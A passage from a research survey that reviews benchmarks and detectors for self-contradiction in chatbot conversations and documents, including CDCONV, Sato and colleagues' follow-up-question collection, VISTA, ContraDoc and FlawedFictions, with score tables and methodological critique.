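History contradictions make up 70.2% of the contradictions in the dataset, role confusion 17.6% and contradictions within a sentence 12.2%. In the 200 unprovoked conversations, the shares were 54%, 18% and 16%, and most of the rest were errors about facts or the current time, which the dataset leaves out. Provocation changed the mix only moderately. The mix differs more between the two bots, with role confusion accounting for 29.9% of PLATO's contradictions and 5.8% of EVA's. A detector that is poor at recognizing role confusion would therefore make PLATO look more consistent than it is.

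Sato and colleagues describe a similar mistake by an English-language bot. One speaker had spent the weekend taking photographs in the snow, and the other mentioned having had rain all weekend. The bot, answering for the first speaker, was asked about the weekend and said it had enjoyed the cold rain, taking the other speaker's experience as its own.

### Why a detector needs the user's turns

In two examples from *CDCONV*, a reader needs the user's questions to tell whether the bot contradicts itself. In the first, a bot says, "Dogs, cats", and later, "I dislike cats. I like all the other animals." The replies conflict because the first answered a question about which animals the bot liked. In the second, a bot says, "I love to eat rice!" and later, "I dislike!" These replies don't conflict, because the user had asked about noodles both times and the bot consistently prefers rice.

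The researchers compared three detectors that differ in how much of the conversation they read. One reads only the bot's two replies, and another reads all four messages. The third uses three classifiers in sequence, one for each kind of contradiction, and gives each classifier only the messages it needs. To look for role confusion, for instance, it reads the last three messages, which are enough to tell whether the final reply answers the user or the bot's own earlier remark. These are the results with RoBERTa, the pretrained classifier that Nie and colleagues also used:

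| Detector reads | Accuracy | F1, history | F1, role confusion | F1, within a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bot's two replies | 75.7% | 63.4% | 46.5% | 29.1% |
| All four messages | 78.6% | 70.9% | 43.3% | 28.8% |
| What each kind requires | 80.4% | 71.0% | 48.1% | 33.0% |

The accuracy column is for a yes-or-no answer, and always answering "no contradiction" would score about 63%. Adding the user's messages raises accuracy by three points, less than the examples suggest, and mainly helps with history contradictions. Many of the contradictions may be visible from the bot's replies alone, or these small classifiers may have used the user's messages poorly. The paper doesn't report how often the user's messages change the correct label, which would help decide between these explanations.

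The same classifiers scored only about 65%, barely better than always answering no, when the researchers trained them on Chinese sentence pairs instead of CDCONV conversations. Even the best detectors failed on contradictions that took some reasoning to spot. One bot said that it worked two or three hours a day and then gave its hours as 8.30 am to 6.30 pm. Another said that it didn't like animals and then that it liked dogs.

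These results seem to conflict with those of Nie and colleagues, whose whole-history detector did worse on chatbots than one that compared utterances in pairs. But Nie and colleagues trained their detectors on contradictions written by people and tested them on ones produced by bots, while the CDCONV detectors were trained and tested on conversations with the same two bots. *Inconsistent dialogue responses and how to recover from them* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) allows a comparison of the two situations in Chinese. Zhang, Jin and colleagues had annotators continue 27,180 conversations with an utterance that contradicted an earlier one, and told them not to simply negate it. They trained RoBERTa detectors on these dialogues or on CDCONV and tested each on both. The table shows the F1 scores.

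| Trained on | Tested on | Two utterances | Utterance with its history |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDCONV | CDCONV | 63.5% | 61.7% |
| Human-written | CDCONV | 48.8% | 23.0% |
| Human-written | Human-written | 72.6% | 90.5% |
| CDCONV | Human-written | 35.1% | 14.6% |

Giving the conversation history to the detector trained on human-written contradictions raised its score by almost 18 points on that kind of data but lowered it by almost 26 on the chatbots' conversations. With the history, it found only 14.7% of the chatbots' contradictions. Flagging every conversation in the chatbot test as contradictory would score 53.3%, more than the detector scored with or without the history.

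The reason may be a surface cue like the one in DECODE. In the version with history, only the contradictory examples end with an utterance that an annotator was asked to write, so a detector can recognize them by style. Some replies can't be judged without the user's turns, but training a detector on whole conversations doesn't ensure that it uses those turns to judge them.

### Follow-up questions as a trigger

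Sato and colleagues wanted a trigger for contradictions that would also occur in ordinary conversation. People seldom ask someone to repeat what they just said, but they often ask for more detail. They examined 50 of the chatbot contradictions that Nie and colleagues had collected and found that follow-up questions had elicited half of them.

To find such questions automatically, they measured how much a question depends on an earlier remark. Let C be a conversation that ends with an utterance containing a question, u_q, and let r be an earlier remark by the other speaker. Their measure is a ratio of two probabilities that BlenderBot assigns to the question:

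FQness = P(u_q | C without the turns between r and u_q) / P(u_q | C without r)

In one conversation, a speaker says that she hurt her toe doing ballet, and several turns later the other asks, "Do you do ballet practice often?" If BlenderBot reads the ballet remark but skips the turns in between, the question is still a natural one to ask. If it reads everything except the ballet remark, nothing prompts the question. Suppose BlenderBot gives the question a probability of 0.002 in the first case and 0.0001 in the second (the figures are invented). The ratio of 20 marks the question as a follow-up to the ballet remark.

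In a preliminary test, seven chatbots answered questions that came three utterances after the remark, and ten annotators judged each reply. At least four annotators saw a contradiction in 6.1% of replies to high-ratio questions, compared with 1.4% for randomly chosen questions. The high-ratio questions therefore triggered more contradictions, but the annotators rarely agreed. At least one annotator saw a contradiction in 38.6% of replies to the high-ratio questions and 35.1% of replies to the random ones.

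For the main collection, Sato and colleagues chose 4,350 contexts from a set of long-running English conversations between acquaintances and had eight models respond to each one. The models were two versions of PLATO, four of BlenderBot, Meta's OPT-66B and ChatGPT. Each model had to continue as the speaker who had made the earlier remark. One model, asked about the ballet practice of the speaker it was playing, replied that it didn't do ballet and had only been watching a performance.

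Three annotators then compared each reply with the remark the question referred to. Sato and colleagues labelled a reply contradictory if at least two annotators said so, and consistent if all three said it was consistent. This gave 10,503 contradictory and 17,271 consistent replies. About a fifth of the replies are in neither group, presumably because exactly one annotator saw a contradiction, so the collection leaves out many of the cases people find hardest.

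Agreement among annotators was still moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa between 0.41 and 0.47, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. One source of disagreement is vague wording. A speaker who had just had a promising interview was asked how it went, and the bot answered that it must have gone well because "they called me back to set up an interview". This contradicts the earlier remark if it refers to the same interview, but makes sense if it refers to a second one.

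The models contradicted themselves at very different rates. Among the labelled replies, 58% of BlenderBot 2's were contradictory, compared with 3% of ChatGPT's. ChatGPT produced only 113 of the 10,503 contradictions, so the collection mostly shows how weaker chatbots contradict themselves.

### Training on chatbots' contradictions instead of people's

Sato and colleagues used their collection to test whether the source of the training data matters. They trained two RoBERTa detectors in the same way, one on items from DECODE and the other on items from their own collection, each with 8,023 contradictory and 8,023 consistent items. The input to both detectors was a reply and one earlier remark. To test the second detector on unfamiliar models, they trained it eight times, each time leaving out replies from the model it would be tested on and every conversation used in the test.

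They also built tests from two other dialogue collections, Topical-Chat and DailyDialog, where the questions were not limited to follow-ups. The table gives accuracy on all the tests, which are half contradictory and half consistent. The last column shows results for another detector, which they trained on all 31,210 DECODE items.

| Test | Trained on 16,046 DECODE items | Trained on 16,046 chatbot replies | Trained on all of DECODE |
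|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written contradictions (DECODE) | 95.2% | 84.2% | 95.8% |
| Eight unfamiliar models, average | 59.4% | 74.9% | 61.3% |
| Seven models, Topical-Chat | 55–68% | 70–82% | 57–71% |
| Seven models, DailyDialog | 52–61% | 64–77% | 52–66% |
| Nie and colleagues' chatbot conversations | 74.9% | 78.7% | 82.9% |

With equal amounts of data, the detector trained on chatbots' replies scored higher on every model in every chatbot test. The Topical-Chat and DailyDialog tests have only 100 replies per model, so any one of those comparisons could be due to chance, but the same detector scored higher in all 14. Doubling the DECODE data barely helped on the eight unfamiliar models. Chatbots' contradictions evidently differ enough from human-written ones that adding more human-written examples is a poor substitute for training on chatbots' replies.

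However, the comparison is less fair than it looks because of how Sato and colleagues chose the replies. Each model generated 100 candidates for each context, and the researchers kept the one that Nie and colleagues' detector scored as most likely to be a contradiction. This made contradictions easier to find, but it also means that even the replies annotators labelled consistent had the highest contradiction scores among their candidates from a DECODE-type detector. The tests, including those built in the same way from Topical-Chat and DailyDialog, therefore contain many likely false alarms for the DECODE-trained detector.

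Sato and colleagues also trained a detector on four collections of sentence pairs and no DECODE dialogues. It averaged 64.8% on the eight unfamiliar models, compared with 59.4% for the DECODE-trained detector, although it did nearly ten points worse on human-written contradictions. Selection therefore probably explains some of the DECODE-trained detector's low score on those models. But 64.8% is still about ten points below the detector that learned from chatbots, so selection is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

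The other result comes from Nie and colleagues' chatbot conversations, the only chatbot test in the table whose replies no detector had selected. The detector trained on all of DECODE scored highest on this test, with 82.9%. Sato and colleagues suggest that it benefited because both DECODE and the test contain conversations between people who have just met, whereas their own collection contains conversations between acquaintances. Training on chatbots' replies clearly helps a detector with other replies chosen in the same way, but the evidence that it helps with unselected replies is weaker.

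Part of the gain also comes from ambiguous cases. Of the contradictions that only the chatbot-trained detector caught, 51.3% were labeled contradictions by just two of the three annotators, compared with 43.3% of those that both detectors caught. The detector seems to have learned both what chatbots' contradictions look like and which borderline cases Sato and colleagues' annotators count as contradictions.

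### Language models as judges

*VISTA* tested recent language models on 250 contradictory and 250 consistent dialogues from Sato and colleagues' collection, because ordinary dialogue benchmarks contain so few contradictions. In a sample from the four benchmarks used for the paper's main tests, human annotators labelled only 8 of 888 claims as contradicted, even though the sample included 20 conversations chosen because a model had flagged them for contradictions.

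In the simpler set-up, the model acted as an LLM judge, reading the dialogue and giving a verdict. The false-positive rates below were calculated from the published precision and recall.

| LLM judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.4% | 91.6% | 86.8% | 89.1% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.2% | 89.8% | 63.6% | 74.5% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.8% | 68.0% | 74.8% | 71.2% | 35% |
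| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.4% | 51.9% | 94.4% | 67.0% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.0% | 86.7% | 52.0% | 65.0% | 8% |

Llama-3.1-8B has a higher F1 than DeepSeek-V3 only because it flagged about 455 of the 500 dialogues. Flagging all 500 would give an F1 of 66.7%, almost the same as Llama's 67.0%. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy shows that it was far better at telling dialogues with contradictions from those without, but it missed nearly half of the contradictions.

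GPT-5 found more contradictions than GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, with almost the same false-positive rate. Its rate of 8% is better than it sounds, because an earlier detector had rated the consistent replies in this collection as suspicious. However, Sato and colleagues had left out replies that only one of the three annotators called contradictory, and half of the test dialogues were contradictory, so GPT-5's precision would probably be lower in ordinary conversations.

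### Checking a dialogue claim by claim

The second set-up is the *VISTA* method itself, which its developers designed for assistants that answer from a retrieved document. It works through the assistant's turns in order and keeps a list of what the assistant has said so far:

1. The model reads the conversation and splits the assistant's current turn into separate claims, replacing pronouns with names. It also writes down what the turn takes for granted. "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique" yields the claim that embroidery is one.
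2. The model compares each claim with the document and the list of earlier claims, and labels it verified or unverifiable.
3. For each unverifiable claim, the model chooses a reason. The claim may be contradicted, lack evidence, express uncertainty or a refusal, or be out of scope, which covers opinions and personal experiences.
4. The method adds verified and out-of-scope claims to the list, drops the others and moves to the next turn.

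Only the first step uses the conversation. In the second and third, the model receives a claim, the document and the list, which keeps the prompts short and the check focused on written evidence. This works for a claim such as "Big Science Park is an indoor laboratory" when the document describes an outdoor one.

It works badly for small talk, such as the earlier example in which the assistant says its brother is out of town and then says he is in the city. Under the rules above, the first claim is listed as out of scope because it is about the assistant's personal life. The model then has to decide whether the second claim conflicts with the first without seeing the conversation, so it doesn't know that the assistant has only one brother. If there were two brothers, the claims could both be true.

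Without the history in these steps, GPT-5's F1 was only 24.9%. It found 38 of the 250 contradictions and raised 17 false alarms. When the developers added the full dialogue to the second and third steps, GPT-5 found 216 contradictions with 36 false alarms, for an F1 of 86.1%. Every other model improved too:

| Model | Claims only | Claims and dialogue history | History, without the list of earlier claims |
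|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.9% | 86.1% | 85.1% |
| GPT-4o | 72.7% | 82.0% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.6% | 74.6% | 69.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.6% | 72.7% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 42.7% | 19.1% |

The missing history can't fully explain GPT-5's low score, because GPT-4o scored 72.7% with the same kind of claim lists. GPT-4o apparently treated two claims about "the assistant's brother" as being about the same person, while GPT-5 did not. GPT-5's approach is defensible, since the claims alone don't establish that the brother is the same person.

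The instructions may also have contributed. They define a contradicted claim as one that the document contradicts, and classify personal experience as out of scope. Sato and colleagues' dialogues come with no document and are mostly about the speakers' lives. A model that followed the instructions literally would put almost everything out of scope and report few contradictions. The developers don't say which reasons GPT-5 gave for the 212 contradictions it missed, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Testing the model without the history, and with instructions rewritten for small talk, would separate them.

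The last column shows that the list of earlier claims adds almost nothing for GPT-5 once it can read the dialogue, but adds more than 22 points for DeepSeek-V3. Weaker models seem to have trouble picking out which earlier remark matters, and the list helps them find it. The claim-by-claim method with history therefore beat the plain judge for GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B, while GPT-5 did better, at 89.1%, when it just read the dialogue and gave a verdict.

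### How far these scores apply to newer chatbots

The *VISTA* results appear to be the most recent published scores on either collection. They come from a single run with GPT-5 at default or low reasoning settings, so a newer model or GPT-5 with more time to reason could well do better.

Chatbots' output has changed more than the benchmark scores show. If the 250 contradictory dialogues were a random sample of Sato and colleagues' collection, only about three came from ChatGPT, and the rest came from models that contradict themselves within a few turns about simple things, such as whether they do ballet. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) describes a different failure in more recent models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 30B. When asked for a calculated amount in a dialogue, they often give the answer first and explain it afterwards. Sometimes the explanation leads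 to a different amount, usually without acknowledging the conflict. This is a contradiction within a single reply, the kind on which the CDCONV detectors did worst, and finding it may require following a calculation.

A good score on these collections also doesn't mean that a model can detect conflicts that have to be inferred. In *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue*, where the conflicts are between the user's own requests, GPT-5.5 recognized 11.67% of the implicit conflicts and Claude Opus 4.8 recognized 40%. In one example, a user plans a trip with his wife and children and later asks for a wine-pairing dinner and a late-night jazz show. The second request doesn't explicitly contradict the first, so to detect the conflict a model has to take into account what the children would do that evening.

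## Short documents with one planted contradiction

Dialogue benchmarks usually specify which utterance to check, whereas in a document the contradiction could be anywhere. ContraDoc (Li et al., 2023) has 449 documents with one planted contradiction each and 442 with none. The documents range from 100 to 2,200 tokens (words or parts of words), so the longest fill about three pages. ContraDoc also records where each contradiction is, while WikiContradiction, an earlier collection of Wikipedia articles, labels only whether an article contradicts itself.

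### How GPT-4 and human annotators made ContraDoc

Li and colleagues took news articles, Wikipedia articles and plot summaries, assumed that they were consistent, and edited them in four steps:

1. GPT-4 picked several statements in a document and wrote a contradiction of each. It tended to change only a few words, so the researchers also had it write a second version in different wording.
2. A program made four candidate documents for each statement. It either inserted one of the two versions or substituted it for the original statement.
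3. Two filters removed candidates that read badly. One compared the document's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the words, before and after the edit, and allowed a rise of at most 0.01 to 0.03. The other used BERT, a language model from 2018, to check that the new sentence fitted between its neighbours.
4. Two annotators saw the document with the original and planted statements highlighted. The document stayed in the dataset only if both agreed that the statements conflicted, that the position made sense and that the whole was acceptable as a contradictory document.

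The planted statement replaces the original in 271 documents and appears alongside it in 178. After a replacement, the document contradicts itself only if another passage repeats or implies what the original said. These contradictions are probably harder to notice than those created by insertion, but the paper doesn't give separate scores for the two methods.

The 442 consistent documents include some that GPT-4 had edited but that both annotators judged free of contradiction. This gives some protection against the problem in DECODE, where only the contradictory dialogues ended with something written on instruction. The paper doesn't report how many of the consistent documents had been edited, so it's unclear how much protection this gives. Li and colleagues acknowledge that automatically planted contradictions don't always resemble the mistakes people make. In FIND, a later benchmark of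 long professional documents, experts plant the errors instead.

The annotators sorted the contradictions into eight types, and a document can have more than one type. The last column of the table shows how often GPT-4 included the planted sentence when asked for the five most suspicious sentences.

| Type | Example of a conflict | Documents | Found by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | All donors are 20 to 45; one donor is 70 | 65 | 87.7% |
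| Negation | A woman donated a kidney; she never did | 87 | 85.1% |
| Content | The kidney went to a stranger; it went to a close friend | 288 | 74.7% |
| Relation | Two people are married; they are siblings | 25 | 72.0% |
| Factual | A road is in New York; it is in California | 54 | 66.7% |
| Opinion | A doctor praises a project; he says it had no impact | 101 | 61.4% |
| Causal | Someone slams a door; this makes it open | 36 | 55.6% |
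| Emotion | Rescuers search for a boy worriedly; they search happily | 86 | 50.0% |

The types near the bottom depend more on what a reader expects. For example, rescuers searching happily for a missing boy would be strange but not impossible.

### Three tasks and the scores of 2023

In the first task, the model reads a document and answers only yes or no to whether it contains a contradiction. In the second, the model is told that the document contains one contradiction and must pick the five sentences most likely to reveal it. In the third, called judge-then-find, the model answers yes or no and, if yes, quotes the conflicting sentences.

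The second and third tasks use the evidence hit rate, the share of documents for which the model's quotations include the planted sentence. A program uses a text-similarity score to accept near-exact matches, so a small copying error doesn't count as a miss. The model doesn't have to quote the text that the planted sentence contradicts, because the sentence may conflict with several passages. It can therefore score a hit by quoting a sentence that seems out of place, without identifying what it contradicts. Choosing five sentences at random gives a hit rate of 16%.

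In judge-then-find, the published hit rate covers only the contradictory documents that the model flagged. The last column below covers all of them.

| Model | Yes/no: accuracy | Yes/no: recall | Top five: hit rate | Judge-then-find: recall | Judge-then-find: false-positive rate | Judge-then-find: flagged with planted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 50.1% | 0.2% | 42.8% | 41% | 26% | 16.8% |
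| GPT-4 | 53.8% | 8.0% | 70.2% | 39% | 6% | 35.6% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 52.0% | 13.4% | 48.2% | 83% | 76% | 33.7% |
| Llama 2 | 50.5% | 38.3% | 20.4% | 95% | 98% | 13.8% |

The false-positive rates are calculated from the paper's other figures. GPT-3.5's recall in judge-then-find is also calculated this way, because the paper's precision, recall and F1 for that model appear to be shifted by one column.

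GPT-4 flagged 39% of the contradictory documents. The paper's text understates this as 19.6%, which is GPT-4's true positives as a share of all documents, about half of which are consistent.

No model did much better than guessing on the yes/no task. But GPT-4's recall rose from 8% to 39% when it also had to give evidence, and its false-positive rate stayed low. Since the model and documents were the same, the low yes/no score was partly due to the prompt, which ended with an instruction to answer only "yes" or "no". When GPT-4 was told that there was a contradiction and given five guesses, it found the planted sentence in 70.2% of documents. Allowing five guesses is more lenient than asking for a short list of quotations, but GPT-4 usually put the right sentence first or second. It could evidently locate many contradictions that it didn't report when it had to decide whether there was one.

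Li and colleagues also gave the models one of the two conflicting sentences and asked them to find the other. GPT-4 succeeded in 77.2% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 51.6%.

### GPT-4 compared with human readers

For the human comparison, people did the judge-then-find task on 75 contradictory and 75 consistent documents, one reader per document. None of them had checked the dataset during its construction. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

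| | Contradictory documents flagged | Flagged with planted sentence | Consistent documents wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human readers | 27 of 75 | 20 (26.7%) | 10 of 75 |
| GPT-4 | 30 of 75 | 26 (34.7%) | 7 of 75 |
| GPT-3.5 | 31 of 75 | 8 (10.7%) | 23 of 75 |

Li and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 can outperform humans on this task. The difference is six documents out of 75, which could easily be due to chance, so it is safer to conclude that GPT-4 and the human readers did about equally well. The readers were also not professional editors looking for errors in their own field.

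The low human score is weak evidence of whether the contradictions are real, because the annotators who verified them saw the two statements highlighted, while the readers in this test had to find them. Li and colleagues suggest that people lose track of details in a long text, which fits the psychological research they cite.

### Why distant contradictions were easier to find

Li and colleagues expected models to have more trouble when the conflicting passages were far apart. The annotators recorded how close to the planted sentence a reader could find evidence against it, and the results of the top-five task went the other way:

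| Nearest conflicting text | Documents | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the same sentence | 73 | 37.0% | 50.7% |
| Up to four sentences away | 220 | 38.6% | 63.2% |
| More than four sentences away | 155 | 51.0% | 89.0% |

The paper's explanation is that the distance between conflicting statements is correlated with the type of contradiction. Emotion contradictions appear in 40% of the plot summaries but in only 14% of the news articles and 5.3% of the Wikipedia articles, and GPT-4 did worst on them. An inappropriate emotion usually conflicts with the scene around it, whereas an encyclopedia article may give a number in its introduction and repeat it much later. If near contradictions are more often about emotions and distant ones about numbers, the distant ones will look easier to detect even if distance itself makes detection harder.

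The type of contradiction probably doesn't fully explain GPT-4's result on distant contradictions. GPT-4 found 89.0% of them, a higher rate than for any single type, including numeric contradictions. If type alone determined the rate, it would fall between the rates for the easiest and hardest types, so some of the distant contradictions must have been easier to find than is typical for their type.

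The annotators' check may have favoured obvious contradictions when the conflicting sentences were far apart. Two distant sentences have to conflict plainly for both annotators to accept them, while a sentence that clashes with its neighbours can rely on the context to make the conflict clear. Insertion may also contribute, if it produced more of the distant cases. The paper doesn't report hit rates by distance within each type, which would help to separate these explanations. ContraDoc therefore can't rule out that distance makes contradictions harder to detect.

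GPT-4's hit rate was 64.0% on documents under 500 tokens, 74.1% on those between 1,000 and 1,500, and 68.1% on the longest. Five guesses cover a smaller share of a long document, so these similar rates mean that GPT-4 did somewhat better on longer documents, at least up to 2,200 tokens.

### Training a small model to cover the whole document

In *Think Wider, Detect Sharper*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2025) noticed that Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, often changed its verdict when it reasoned step by step about the same document more than once. Each attempt covered a different handful of sentences and left out the rest, so they trained the model to refer to more of the document before answering.

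Their training documents were short stories from the internet and invented texts from a question-answering dataset. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, planted contradictions in them by inserting, replacing, deleting or swapping sentences. In the deletion example, Mary waters her plants less because they are wilting, and the edit removes the mention of wilting. This leaves her decision unexplained, but no two statements conflict. Some of the training examples therefore follow a looser definition of contradiction than the one used here.

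The training had two stages. The model first learned to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, on 2,928 documents that R1 had judged correctly. Reinforcement learning on 2,000 more documents followed. The model wrote several answers for each document, and the training made answers with above-average rewards more likely. The reward has three parts:

R = R_format + R_cover + R_accuracy

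R_format is 1 if the answer has the required layout and 0 otherwise. R_cover is the share of the document's numbered sentences that the reasoning mentions. R_accuracy depends on the verdict and the evidence, where n is the number of sentences in the answer key and m the number of those that the model quoted:

| Document | Model's answer | R_accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | Yes, with correct evidence | 1 + m/n |
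| Contradictory | Yes, with wrong evidence | −1 |
| Contradictory | No | 0 |
| Consistent | No | 1 |
| Consistent | Yes | 0 |

These values determine how sure a model should be before it flags a document. If q is the probability that the document is contradictory, and h is the probability that the model would then quote all the right evidence, saying yes earns q(2h − (1 − h)) on average and saying no earns 1 − q. Yes is the better answer when qh, the probability that both the flag and its evidence are right, is above 1/3, so the reward encourages some flags that are more likely to be wrong than right.

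On judge-then-find, Chen and colleagues count a contradictory document as correct only if the model both flags it and finds the evidence. By this measure, accuracy rose from 38.5% to 51.1%. The lower figure is for the untrained model with step-by-step reasoning. With a plain prompt the same model scored 48.1%, because it answered no to most documents, and always answering no would score 49.6%. Accuracy alone therefore hides most of what changed:

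| Llama 3.1-8B | Accuracy | Flagged with correct evidence | Consistent documents wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 48.1% | 10.0% | 13% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 38.5% | 43.2% | 66% |
| After imitating DeepSeek-R1 | 44.9% | 42.3% | 52% |
| After reinforcement learning | 51.1% | 45.2% | 43% |

The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall. With step-by-step reasoning, the model found far more contradictions. The training then mainly reduced its false alarms, though it still wrongly flagged more than two in five consistent documents.

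Its answers also became more stable. Two runs of the untrained model with step-by-step reasoning were both right or both wrong on 59.6% of documents. Chance agreement at the same accuracy would be about 53%, so which documents the model got right was close to random. After training, agreement rose to 76.2%.

The coverage reward is prominent in the paper, but it raised accuracy only from 49.6% to 51.1%. It raised the share of sentences mentioned from 25% to 85% and the average answer length from 486 to 809 words. A range such as "[1-3]" counts as mentioning all three sentences, so a model can earn the reward by listing ranges without comparing their contents. The training data may also contain a surface cue, since the consistent documents were originals and a language model had edited the contradictory ones.

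### Deleting the evidence and asking again

Tan and colleagues changed how they questioned the model without changing the model itself. Their method, redact-and-retry, is the repeated search described earlier. A program deletes the sentences that the model quotes as evidence, asks again until the model answers no, and pools all the quotations. The verdict still comes from the first round. In a final filtering step, the model receives only the pooled sentences and picks out those that are inconsistent.

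The filter has a constrained version, which must keep at least one sentence, and an unconstrained version, which may reject them all. If it rejects them all, the verdict changes to "no".

The comparison also includes self-criticism, where the model reviews its first answer and revises it if it isn't confident, and self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over several runs and pools the evidence. The table gives GPT-4o's results on ContraDoc. The hit rate covers all contradictory documents, and the average number of quotations covers those the model flagged.

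| Method | Recall | False-positive rate | Hit rate | Sentences quoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct question | 76.3% | 39.9% | 53.6% | 2.1 |
| Redact-and-retry, no filter | 76.3% | 39.9% | 63.4% | 6.4 |
| Redact-and-retry, constrained filter | 76.3% | 39.9% | 57.1% | 2.3 |
| Redact-and-retry, unconstrained filter | 71.2% | 35.6% | 54.8% | 2.9 |
| Self-consistency | 78.7% | 29.7% | 55.6% | 3.0 |
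| Self-criticism | 67.0% | 14.4% | 49.0% | 2.1 |

Asking the model again raised the hit rate by almost ten points but tripled the number of sentences someone would have to check. The constrained filter shortened that list but also removed most of the gain. The remaining improvement of 3.5 points required about four more model calls per flagged document.

GPT-4o also reported contradictions in consistent documents. It quoted 6.4 sentences on average from contradictory documents and the same number from consistent ones it had wrongly flagged, so the number of quoted sentences doesn't help a reader tell them apart. Tan and colleagues prefer redact-and-retry with the constrained filter because they focus on evidence. An editor who has to follow up every flag might prefer self-criticism, which cut GPT-4o's false-positive rate from 39.9% to 14.4% but lowered its hit rate by 4.6 points. Self-criticism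 worked much less well with the weaker Llama 3.2-90B, whose recall fell from 61.6% to 26.7%.

ContraDoc's answer key contains only the planted sentence, so the practical maximum for evidence precision is 50%, which a model gets by correctly quoting both conflicting sentences, as the prompt asks. On the contradictory documents it flagged, GPT-4o averaged 34.9% with the direct question and 38.3% with redact-and-retry and the constrained filter.

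To test documents with more than one contradiction, Tan and colleagues built ContraDocPaired by joining contradictory documents in pairs, the longest with the shortest. This gave 224 documents with two planted sentences each, and a hit requires finding both. With the direct question, GPT-4o never found both, so its hit rate was 0%. Its evidence recall in the documents it flagged was 40%, so it must have found one planted sentence in 80% of them. It quoted about two sentences per document, enough for one contradiction.

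Redact-and-retry without a filter found both planted sentences in 35.1% of the paired documents, which shows why asking again is useful when a document may contain several contradictions. With the constrained filter, the figure fell to 5.4% because the filter rejected about a third of the correct evidence. The verdicts on this dataset are less informative, since a detector could score well by noticing the change of subject where two texts were joined. The contradictory documents average 76 sentences and switch to an unrelated subject partway through, while the consistent ones average 37 sentences and keep to one subject.

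### What has changed since 2023

Most later scores on ContraDoc come from prompts that ask for a verdict and quotations together, in nearly the same words as Li and colleagues' prompt. The figures for the two DeepSeek models are calculated from the accuracy and F1 that Chen and colleagues report.

| Model | Contradictory documents flagged | Flagged with correct evidence | Consistent documents wrongly flagged | Accuracy of the verdict |
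|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 of 2023 | 39% | 36% | 6% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42% | 39% | 8% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 54% | 40% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76% | 64% | 37% | 70% |
| GPT-4o with self-criticism | 67% | 49% | 14% | 77% |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 found far more contradictions than GPT-4, but they also raised about seven times as many false alarms, and their verdicts were only slightly more accurate. Most of the difference is that they report contradictions more readily. Their higher evidence scores don't prove that they are better at locating contradictions, because GPT-4 could already pick out 70.2% of the planted sentences when told that there was one.

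The prompt affected the accuracy of the verdict more than the choice of model did. Asking GPT-4o to criticize its own answer raised its accuracy by nine points, more than the gap between GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1. In 2023, asking GPT-4 for evidence raised its accuracy from 53.8% to 66%.

Some apparent differences come only from the metrics. The trained Llama model's 51.1% isn't directly comparable to GPT-4's 53.8% on the yes/no task, because it comes from a stricter measure that also requires evidence. On that stricter measure, GPT-4 would have scored about 64%, in line with the 63% to 65% scored by the three larger models that Chen and colleagues tested in 2025. Tan and colleagues also accept looser matches between a quotation and the answer key, which may raise their hit rates a little.

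The clearest sign that the models themselves have improved comes from Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*. They asked gpt-6-sol, a recent general-purpose model, for a verdict with a probability and no explanation, which is close to the original yes/no task. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of contradictory and consistent items judged correctly, was 77.1%. GPT-4's 53.8% is almost the same measure, because ContraDoc has nearly equal numbers of contradictory and consistent documents. But the 77.1% covers both ContraDoc and ROSCOE, a collection of step-by-step reasoning, so the improvement on ContraDoc alone could be larger or smaller than 23 points.

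Liu and colleagues mainly studied decision models, which return a label and a probability instead of text and are far cheaper to run. The best of the five scored 73.3% on the same pool. Another, jev, missed 49% of ContraDoc's contradictory documents.

ContraDoc's documents and labels have been public since 2023, and its source texts were public before that. A newer model might have memorized the original article and could then identify the altered sentence without comparing two passages in the document.

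### Planted plot holes in stories

Fiction is a useful test because a story's facts hold only within the story, so general knowledge helps less in spotting a conflict. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025) introduces FlawedFictions, a benchmark made by planting plot holes in fairy tales, myths and other short stories. A language model divides a story into three acts and lists facts from the first. It then picks a fact of moderate importance and rewrites the whole story as if that fact were false. A program joins the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts.

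In an invented example, a prince is blind in the first act of the original story but can see in the rewritten version, so in the combined story a blind prince may read a letter in the final act. The reader has to infer from the letter that he can see. At least three people checked each plot hole, and the researchers kept the ones that a majority accepted, about 70%. The benchmark has 207 stories with a planted plot hole and 207 unedited ones, averaging 731 words.

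If a story has a plot hole, a stricter score also requires the model to quote at least one sentence that contains the error and at least one that establishes the contradicted fact. Always answering "no error" scores 50% with or without this requirement. ContraDoc's hit rate requires only the sentence that contains the error.

| | Verdict | Verdict and location |
|---|---|---|
| Human readers | 76% | 68% |
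| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 67% |
| o1, low reasoning effort | 71% | 65% |
| GPT-4o, step-by-step reasoning | 64% | 58% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 63% | 47% |
| Classifier comparing sentence pairs | 53% | 4% |

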